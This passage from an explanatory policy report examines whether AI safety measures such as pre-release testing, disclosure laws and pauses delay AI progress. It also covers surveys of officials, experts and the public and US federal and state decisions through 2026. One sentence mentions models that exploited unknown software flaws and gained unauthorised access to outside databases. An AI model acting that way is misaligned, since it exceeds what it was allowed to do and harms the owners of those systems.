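# The belief that safety measures delay AI progress, and its effect on policy

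## What is the belief, and how can it keep a safety measure from being adopted?

Safety measures are steps that artificial intelligence (AI) companies, or the governments that oversee them, take to reduce the risk that an AI system does harm. Examples include testing a model before its release, publishing its known dangers, guarding it against theft, bringing in outside auditors, requiring a licence, and pausing work. Many officials and company leaders hold the delay belief, which is that safety measures slow AI progress, meaning growth in what AI systems can do. This is a belief about facts, and whether it is true can depend on the measure.

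According to the delay argument, a government or company should reject or weaken a safety measure because the measure slows AI progress. President Trump used this argument on 21 May 2026, when he postponed the signing of an executive order on vetting powerful AI models a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

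Someone who believes that safety measures delay AI progress needs further premises to argue against adopting one. A yearly roadworthiness test keeps a car off the road for a morning, but hardly anyone thinks this settles whether to have the test. Likewise, an official can believe that a rule will slow AI and still vote for it. A belief about delay can also keep a bill from passing even if the belief is false. There are therefore three separate questions: how many people hold the belief, whether it stops them from acting, and whether it is true.

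### From the belief to a rejected measure

Someone who wants to reject a particular measure because of delay needs four claims:

1. The measure slows AI progress.
2. The slowdown is large enough to matter.
3. The cost of the slowdown exceeds the risk that the measure removes.
4. No cheaper version of the measure would do.

A speaker who objects only that a rule "would slow innovation" has stated the first claim and left the listener to supply the rest.

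One possible safety measure is a rule requiring 30 days of testing by an outside body before a developer releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a similar bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, already invites developers to give the government voluntary access to a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to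 other trusted partners.

The rule delays a release, which is different from slowing AI progress, because the developer's researchers can train the next model while the testers examine the finished one. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their "product release timelines" should allow for the 30 days.

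How much a 30-day test slows a developer depends on whether work on the next model continues during the test. Suppose the developer releases a model every 120 days. If the work continues, each model arrives 30 days late, but the interval stays at 120 days and the delay doesn't grow. If that work has to wait, perhaps because the developer needs revenue from the release or lessons from its users, the interval grows to 150 days and the pace drops by a fifth. The Gottheimer bill would also require a new review after a substantial modification, so a developer that often makes such changes would wait more than once per model.

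Outside testing already takes place. The UK's AI Security Institute has typically tested models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The rule adds less than 30 days where that period overlaps with tests that would have happened anyway, though it may add the full month where testers have to queue. ITPro also relays a report that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Outsiders cannot check how much of the voluntary 30 days the American reviews use, because the administration had still not published its testing framework in September, despite finishing it by early August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, however,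 called the review of Astra "productive".

A person may accept that the rule causes a month's delay and still think a month is too short to matter. A hospital that takes a year to adopt a new system will barely notice the delay, but a company whose rival releases next week will. The industry seems to care about the length. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft Trump rejected in May allowed the government up to 90 days, some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the signed order settled on 30.

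**Does the harm from delay exceed the risk removed?** Someone who considers a month's delay a real loss can still think the test is worthwhile, depending on how likely the testers are to find a problem and how bad it would be. The length of the delay also depends on the rule. Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, so a bad result could delay release beyond the review itself. But that extra delay would affect models in which the testers found a problem, so an opponent can't count it as pure waste. If the government missed its own deadline, the developer could release the model, which limits the delay a slow agency can cause.

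Someone who accepts the opponents' arguments so far has a reason to reject this rule, but not yet a reason to reject every rule, because a version that causes less delay might be enough. The window could shrink to 14 days. The testers could also start earlier. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to every frontier developer. Evaluators who already know a model might need little time at the end. Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, has no general waiting period before release like Gottheimer's. The government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than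 50 people killed or seriously injured.

The June order is a lighter version of the safety measure because it is voluntary. Gottheimer argues that this is not enough. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he concedes that responsible developers cooperate now, but says "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". His disagreement with the White House is largely about the fourth claim, and depends on whether the lighter version still removes the risk. If it does, the delay argument supports redesigning the measure but not dropping it.

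### What slows down, and under which measure

Research, release and adoption can each slow down while the others continue. In *Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman lists harms that slower AI would cause: cancer deaths because drugs are discovered later, car crashes that self-driving cars would have prevented, pupils without digital tutors, and worse climate change without better battery materials. Several of these harms depend on when people get to use a system, so a rule on road approval for driverless cars could lead to more crashes without affecting AI laboratories. Carvão's *The Dual Imperative* (2025) argues that containing catastrophic risks requires new technical inventions and that regulation has to create the incentive for companies to pursue them. On that view, a rule may redirect some of the research it appears to stop.

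The kinds of safety measure differ even more. California's Senate Bill 53 is mainly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that the law lets frontier companies design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, while government bodies check the claims. A company has to write documents, but it doesn't have to hold a model for a month while an agency reviews it. That may be why large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Representative Sam Liccardo notes this shared support in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

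Security measures are harder to classify because only some of them could cause delay. The June order directs federal agencies to harden their own networks, which takes none of a developer's time. But locking down a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief would copy) hinders the developer's own staff every working day. That could slow research, whereas a test before release would not.

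The delay from licensing depends on how fast an agency works. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that would forbid anyone to deploy a covered model, even as open source, without complying with a federal evaluation programme. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. A pause goes further. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills that would halt systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process is running. Nobody can say how long that would take, because the review process does not exist yet. Evidence that such a pause would delay AI progress by years would not show that a duty to publish a safety plan causes any delay.

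Some people want safety measures to delay AI progress. They support pacing, which means slowing development on purpose so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argued for it in September 2026. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, spent on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", CBS News reports. Like opponents of regulation, these people believe that safety measures delay progress, and their proposals depend on it, because a pacing measure that delays nothing has failed. Gottheimer, who belongs to neither group, says that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", so for him any delay is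 a side effect to keep small.

### The case that advocates make

The delay argument is part of an older dispute about new technology in general. The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the innovator. Furman, an opponent, describes it as support for delaying AI "until it is proven absolutely safe". This is a severe description; the Rio Declaration of 1992, an agreement on the environment, asks only that governments not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. "Permissionless innovation", a phrase the policy analyst Adam Thierer used as a book title, puts the burden on the regulator: people may build and sell new things without asking first, and the law steps in when harm appears. Thierer applied this view to AI in testimony to a House committee, backing a moratorium on state AI rules that would "give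 the AI market time to grow". A moratorium blocks a whole class of measures at once, so nobody has to ask how much delay each one would cause or whether a cheaper version would be enough.

Furman makes the most careful case for speed, without denying the risks. He wants regulators to weigh costs against benefits, and to treat the harm from slower AI as just as real as the harm from AI. He would compare AI systems with fallible humans rather than with perfection. He would even allow some systems that currently perform worse than people, because they improve faster than people do and starting early brings the later gains sooner. He also warns that a central licensing body could shield large companies from competition, and that a system in which innovators need permission "would slow progress and the benefits that AI could bring".

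An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI's benefits are tangible while the fears about it are speculative, and that existing law on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection can deal with much of the harm. The forecasts of economic gain it cites range from 1 or 2 percent of US output over a decade to as much as 15 percent. The essay also contends that advanced AI will "proceed apace" whatever Western governments do. That is hard to reconcile with the fear of strangling the technology, unless the fear is that America will lose ground to China, as the essay goes on to argue.

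This is a serious argument about the third claim, but its support for the first is weaker. Furman writes that Europe's AI rules have slowed progress there, but the 2019 study he cites is about a privacy law's effect on venture investment. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute went further after President Biden's 2023 order on AI. In *The Threat of "AI Safety" to American AI Leadership*, published in The National Interest, he asserted that the safety lobby had already slowed both the development and the spread of AI, but he offered no measurement of either.

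Calling the risks speculative is also less accurate than it once was. Ziosi and her co-writers point to models that have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Still, Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories involved $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the advocates can fairly reply that the largest harms remain forecasts.

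### Belief, bargaining position or slogan

An official who says that a measure would slow the country down may believe it, or he may be bargaining or repeating a phrase that everyone around him uses. The order that Trump shelved in May shows how hard it is to tell. Twelve days later he signed a text that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical. The main change was the cut from 90 days to 30. A sincere worry about delay would explain that change, but so would a negotiation, since people who want 14 days have every reason to describe 90 as a threat to the nation's lead.

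Vocabulary does little to distinguish the sides, because both use the word "stifle". The White House says in its order that it will not "stifle" innovation, Gottheimer uses the word to defend mandatory reviews, and Baker Botts uses it to describe the aims of Anthropic's framework. Each side also doubts the other's motives. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies have dismissed the company leaders' call for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving, and Furman thinks enthusiasm for regulation among technology giants "should raise red flags".

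How people react to a shorter delay is a better clue to whether they object to the lost time or to government oversight, because only the first objection should weaken as the window shrinks. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days a "minor win" for the technology industry. He added that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained, and shortening the window further would not remove that fear.

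## How many officials and people in the industry hold it?

Most of the American state and local officials who answered surveys on AI wanted the government to regulate it. We can't tell from this how many believe that safety measures delay AI progress, because officials who believe that may want regulation too. An anonymous survey respondent does have less reason to bargain or repeat a party's phrase than someone giving a speech.

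### State legislators

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked state legislators about the claim that regulation "will stifle innovation". They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part by early 2022, a response rate of about 2 percent. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf.

Asked to choose between two statements, 65 percent of respondents preferred to start regulating now because the risks of waiting were too large. The other statement was that it was too soon to regulate because "we don't know enough about it yet". People who chose it were agreeing that not enough was known, so they can't be counted as holding the delay belief.

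From another pair of statements, 73 percent chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern and that people trying to innovate need to take them more seriously. The alternative was that the benefits for innovation are tremendous and the risks not too difficult to address. The parties hardly differed, as 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the first view.

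The item on stifling innovation also made legislators choose between two answers, that regulating AI is necessary to minimise social and ethical risks or that it will stifle innovation. Republicans were somewhat more likely to choose "stifle innovation", with a p-value of 0.09. If the parties did not differ, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 9 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. The published results don't include the share of legislators who chose "stifle innovation", in either party or overall. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a p-value of 0.09 fits a gap of roughly 10 to 16 points, if everyone answered. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the view is more common among Republicans.

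Even the missing share would understate how many legislators hold the delay belief. A legislator who thought that regulation was necessary and would also slow AI had to pick one statement, and if he picked "necessary", his belief about delay went unrecorded. Those who picked "stifle innovation" were closer to making the delay argument, since they gave the harm to innovation more weight than the need to reduce risk.

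Only 8 percent of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves with little oversight, while 53 percent wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules. The other 38 percent wanted formal regulation, compared with 67 percent of Democrats. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether monitoring and incentives would be enough.

Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns across 12 questions, using responses from the 91 legislators who had answered all of them. A single dimension accounted for 54 percent of the variation, with innovation at one end and ethics, regulation and careful management at the other. Legislators' positions on it had little to do with their party. This suggests that many legislators think of safety and innovation as a trade-off. But the questionnaire may have produced some of the pattern, because several questions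 made legislators choose between the two.

If the 129 replies were a random sample, the margin of error on the 65 percent who wanted to start regulating would be about 8 points either way. The sample was not random, because people who open a survey about AI policy probably care more about it than people who delete the email. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators, though correcting for this would barely change the 73 percent because the parties answered similarly. Nobody took part from California, which has since passed the main state law on frontier models.

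The survey's date is a bigger limitation than its size. Legislators answered about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the questionnaire described AI with examples such as spam filters, the diagnosis of skin cancer and product recommendations. A legislator who thought in 2021 that regulation would stifle innovation was not thinking of a 30-day review of a frontier model. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the early agreement between the parties has since narrowed. The survey is therefore better evidence that a bipartisan majority once wanted to begin regulating than of what legislators believe now.

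### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They questioned 524 elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and 504 in 2023. They asked whether the government should regulate AI, and whether each policy on a list would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050.

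Support for regulation among officials rose from 56 to 74 percent in a year. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT and the publicity that followed caused the increase. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 37 percent expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent expected it to be negative. A year later, the figures were 22 and 55 percent.

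Over both waves, 72 percent backed regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. More supported stricter data privacy rules (80 percent) and retraining for workers (76 percent). Smaller majorities favoured stronger antitrust rules (58 percent), stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55 percent) and audits of hiring systems for bias (52 percent). A majority opposed only universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which 58 percent rejected and 24 percent supported.

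It is easy to favour systems that are "safe, robust, and fair" when nobody has mentioned that a release might have to wait, as was the case here, so the 72 percent doesn't measure how many officials would accept a delay. The results do show that many officials were hopeful about the technology and also supported rules. Since 62 percent expected AI to be good for American innovation, at least a third must have held that view while also backing safety regulation, assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions.

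Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more on policy. Republican officials who opposed a rule therefore probably had reasons other than thinking AI was harmless. They may have expected more delay or other drawbacks from the rule than Democrats did, or trusted the government less. The survey data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

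Many of the officials probably did not hold their opinions strongly. Of those surveyed, 52 percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The officials run towns and counties, where AI policy mostly concerns the government's own use of the technology. Neither Hatz and colleagues nor Jacobson and colleagues surveyed members of Congress or federal civil servants, who have far more say over frontier models.

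### Researchers and company leaders

In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, 56 percent were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Researchers might be expected to resent delay most because it slows their own work. Dislike of the technology does not explain the result, since 76 percent expected AI to benefit them personally. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences who lived in the United States, and they answered between August and October 2024.

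Fifty-three percent of the experts also lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. The two majorities overlap, so at least some experts wanted more regulation but doubted the government would do it well.

Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. People who trust the companies have less reason to accept a delay for outside checks on their work, so industry researchers may be more open to the delay argument than experts overall.

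For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, also in 2024. They invited almost 100,000 published AI researchers from around the world and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and about 4 percent gave an answer to do with regulation. That category covers too little regulation and badly designed regulation as well as too much, so the share most worried about overregulation must have been smaller.

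This figure is low, but even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 11 percent. Few researchers put overregulation first, but the question doesn't measure how many believe that regulation slows their field, since a researcher who is sure it does may still worry more about fraud or lost jobs. More than three quarters of the sample worked at universities or research organisations, so industry is again thinly covered.

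O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 77 percent prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent prioritized directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most mental work. That result comes closer to a choice between safety and speed, but it concerns what researchers should aim for, and someone could choose the safer aim without thinking it takes longer.

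Company leaders have made public statements, though these may be bargaining positions. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in 2023 Altman argued that Americans would be foolish to slow OpenAI's progress, and Microsoft's Brad Smith argued that they could not risk slowing down in case China raced ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that by October 2026 leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Both positions rest on the belief that safety measures delay AI progress.

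A few prominent statements can't show how common either position is among executives. An open letter, even one with more than 1,000 signatures, can't show how common a position is among employees, because it leaves out everyone who read it and declined to sign.

### The public

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre, described in the Los Angeles Times, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

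That answer indicates how people would weigh a delay, but not whether they believe safety measures cause one. Most of the public would apparently see a slower pace as no great loss. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

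The public is much less enthusiastic about AI than the experts are, but the two groups have similar views on regulation. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that in Pew's 2024 survey, 58 percent of American adults worried more about too little regulation and 21 percent about too much. Among the experts, 56 percent worried more about too little. Vox reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had seen signs of "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion" in a 2023 poll. If that divergence exists on regulation, it must be between the public and a smaller elite than the conference speakers Pew surveyed.

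The share of adults who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked the same question both times.

### How wording moves the answers

Polls that ask about the same attitude in different words get quite different results. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about the pace of AI and gave them the option of "not sure", which 16 percent chose (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). The share who said "too quickly" was 63 percent, almost identical to the Associated Press figure, but only 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. The polls were eight months apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, it looks as though some people who say the pace is fine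 have no firm view, while those who say it is too fast tend to mean it.

Poll results change more when the question asks what should happen rather than how things are. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of respondents in 2023 said AI development was too fast. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute that year, 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. The institute is an interested party, since it is a nonprofit that advocates a more measured approach to AI development, according to the Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians*.

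Other pollsters have written the trade-off between safety and speed into their questions. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological leadership. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers the May 2025 Axios Harris poll, which was about companies. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll of registered voters. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reports on an October 2026 survey of about 500 likely voters in each state by Inquire, the firm of Republican pollster Rob Schmidt. The memo on that poll doesn't list who paid for it.

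| Source and poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall: Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% | 9% |
| The Daily Beast: Axios Harris | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly despite possible errors | 77% | 23% |
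| Balara: Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Stanciuc: Inquire, Iowa | Pass reasonable safety measures, even if the US is not always first | Put innovation first, with fewer rules | 67% | 24% |
| Stanciuc: Inquire, Ohio | The same | The same | 67% | 26% |
| Center for AI Policy: AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use America's lead to impose strict safety measures and testing | Move fast to outpace China | 50% | 23% |

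Caution is the more popular answer to every one of these questions, but none of them measures whether people believe that safety measures delay AI progress. The phrase "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" implies that rules cause delay, or at least that they might. Respondents can say whether the delay would be worth it, but not whether they think good rules would cause any delay.

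The wording also favours caution in places. Hardly anyone opposes "reasonable" measures or getting things right. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which encourages people to side with the status quo, and it combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right. Gallup also found that 79 percent of adults consider it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many respondents therefore want both the lead and the rules, which a question that makes them choose one cannot show.

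Support for the fast option was lowest in the Gallup survey, which gave no purpose for speed. Between 20 and 26 percent chose it in the Fox, Inquire and AI Policy Institute questions, which tied speed to a purpose such as innovation or a lead over China. This comparison is loose because the polls differ in date and in whom they questioned, and Gallup also let people say they were unsure. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, provides better evidence because it asked people the same question twice. At first, 19 percent preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33 percent after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, though half still preferred limits.

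A reminder about China raised support for speed by 14 points in a single survey. Officials hear that reminder far more often than voters do, so it may already have shifted the views of many officials.

The alternative offered can change answers even more, as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through online panels that people choose to join. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 percent chose the standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. The wording favored the standards, which were described as preventing the use of AI to create biological weapons, while no regulation was described as placing all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The margins were smaller against milder alternatives. When the survey asked about a single proposal, national-security testing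 of the most capable models, 59 percent supported it and 23 percent opposed it.

The institute also asked about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Such a ban would delay AI progress more than any other measure in the survey. It won 63 percent support when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards. An official could therefore cite the survey to argue either that voters want AI development stopped or that they don't. The institute thinks people choose the ban mainly to reject an unregulated industry, which fits both results.

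Eight days after Trump signed the order inviting developers to submit models for voluntary review, the institute began asking voters whether review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary. Voters preferred required review by 65 to 22 percent, though support for it was lower, at 50 percent, among those under 35.

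## Which government decisions has it shaped?

Officials who reject a safety measure usually give several reasons, often including delay. The belief that safety measures delay AI was decisive if the official would have accepted the same measure on learning that it caused no delay. Nobody can observe that directly, but some officials have dealt with both measures that would delay AI and measures that hardly could, and how they treated each is useful evidence. On that evidence, the belief was decisive in the Pentagon's 2026 policy on military AI. It contributed to most of the other decisions against safety measures, though lobbying, disputes over states' powers or doubt about the risks might have led to many of them anyway.

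### Washington drops its own rules

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office, in January 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House fact sheet explaining the repeal, said Biden's requirements "would stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership", but it named no model that the order had delayed. Companies had to report their tests but didn't need the government's approval to release a model, so the reporting duty took staff time and little else.

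Trump also had other reasons to revoke the order. He had promised to revoke it during his campaign, and the 2024 Republican platform objected to its "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as its effect on innovation. His replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He would probably have revoked the order even if someone had proved that reporting test results delays nothing, because that would have answered only the objection about innovation.

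Six months later the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which Garekar describes as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. Officials argued in the plan that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But they also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. They seem to have expected delay from requirements on companies, but not from safety work that the government does or funds.

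Vice President Vance made the delay argument to foreign governments at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (CIO Dive). More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration that AI should be safe, transparent and trustworthy, but the United States did not. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), Vance also complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

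The declaration was only a pledge, so it could not have delayed AI progress by itself. The administration was opposing European rules in general when it refused to sign. Vance thought those rules would delay progress, but he also objected to foreign governments applying them to American firms.

The Pentagon's policy is the clearest case. In a strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was saying outright that a slowdown poses a greater risk than the one a safety measure would remove, but he estimated neither.

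Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to getting AI into the field, along with contracting and hiring. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he spoke of "blowing up these barriers".

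Hegseth wanted to speed up adoption rather than research, since the companies' own research doesn't wait for Pentagon tests. He had other motives for other parts of the memo, such as the demand that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model, which has little to do with speed. But speed is the only reason he gave for treating tests as blockers, so if they took no time, he would have had no stated reason to waive them.

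The resulting policy may be milder than his language. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a later memo on AI in national security that makes assurance a contract requirement, meaning that systems must be reliable, robust and controllable.

### The campaign against state laws

State legislatures had become the main source of AI rules in the United States. House Republicans tried to block such rules with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the sort of measure Thierer had recommended to Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

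The vote was a heavy defeat for the delay argument, but it doesn't show that all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium rejected the delay belief. A senator could think that state laws slow AI and still put child safety or their state's rights first. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had withdrawn from a compromise with him, said the moratorium could let technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Many Republican governors objected to losing their power to legislate.

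Trump then tried to do part of what Congress had refused to do. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

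In his order, Trump argues that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also says that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and that some reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

Only the complaint about 50 sets of rules has much to do with delay, and it concerns the number of rules rather than their strictness. A company can lose time filling in 50 different forms even if each is harmless, and a single national rule would solve that problem even if it was strict. Officials made a similar complaint about an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But Trump also wanted the national standard to be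 "minimally burdensome", so he objected to more than the variety of state laws.

A bill in Utah is a better test, because it would have caused little delay. House Bill 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. None of these provisions would have made developers wait for official approval. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but the Senate did not pass it.

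The White House called the bill unfixable, which ruled out a quicker version, so it probably objected to any state making such a rule and not to lost time. Its intervention doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He plans to bring the bill back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

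In a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, the administration repeated its request for a minimally burdensome national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these federal actions was a statute.

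Trump's warning not to regulate AI did not deter most states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the warning, that they were increasingly regulating it. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law that year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it, saying it would fragment the rules.

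Colorado has scaled back its 2024 AI Act, which required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to guard against discrimination. When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, well before Trump returned to office, he said publicly that he was worried about its effect on the technology industry. On 14 May 2026 he signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

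xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had both sued over the original act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits gave legislators a reason to rewrite the law whether or not they thought it slowed anything. But they had already postponed it once, in August 2025, before the Justice Department's task force existed. Worry about innovation probably made Polis and the legislature willing to weaken the law, and the lawsuits added pressure to do it quickly. The act regulated how employers and lenders use AI, so any delay would have been mostly in adoption.

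### Governors in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one bill on frontier models and signed another a year later. Senate Bill 1047, which he vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued them if a model caused serious harm.

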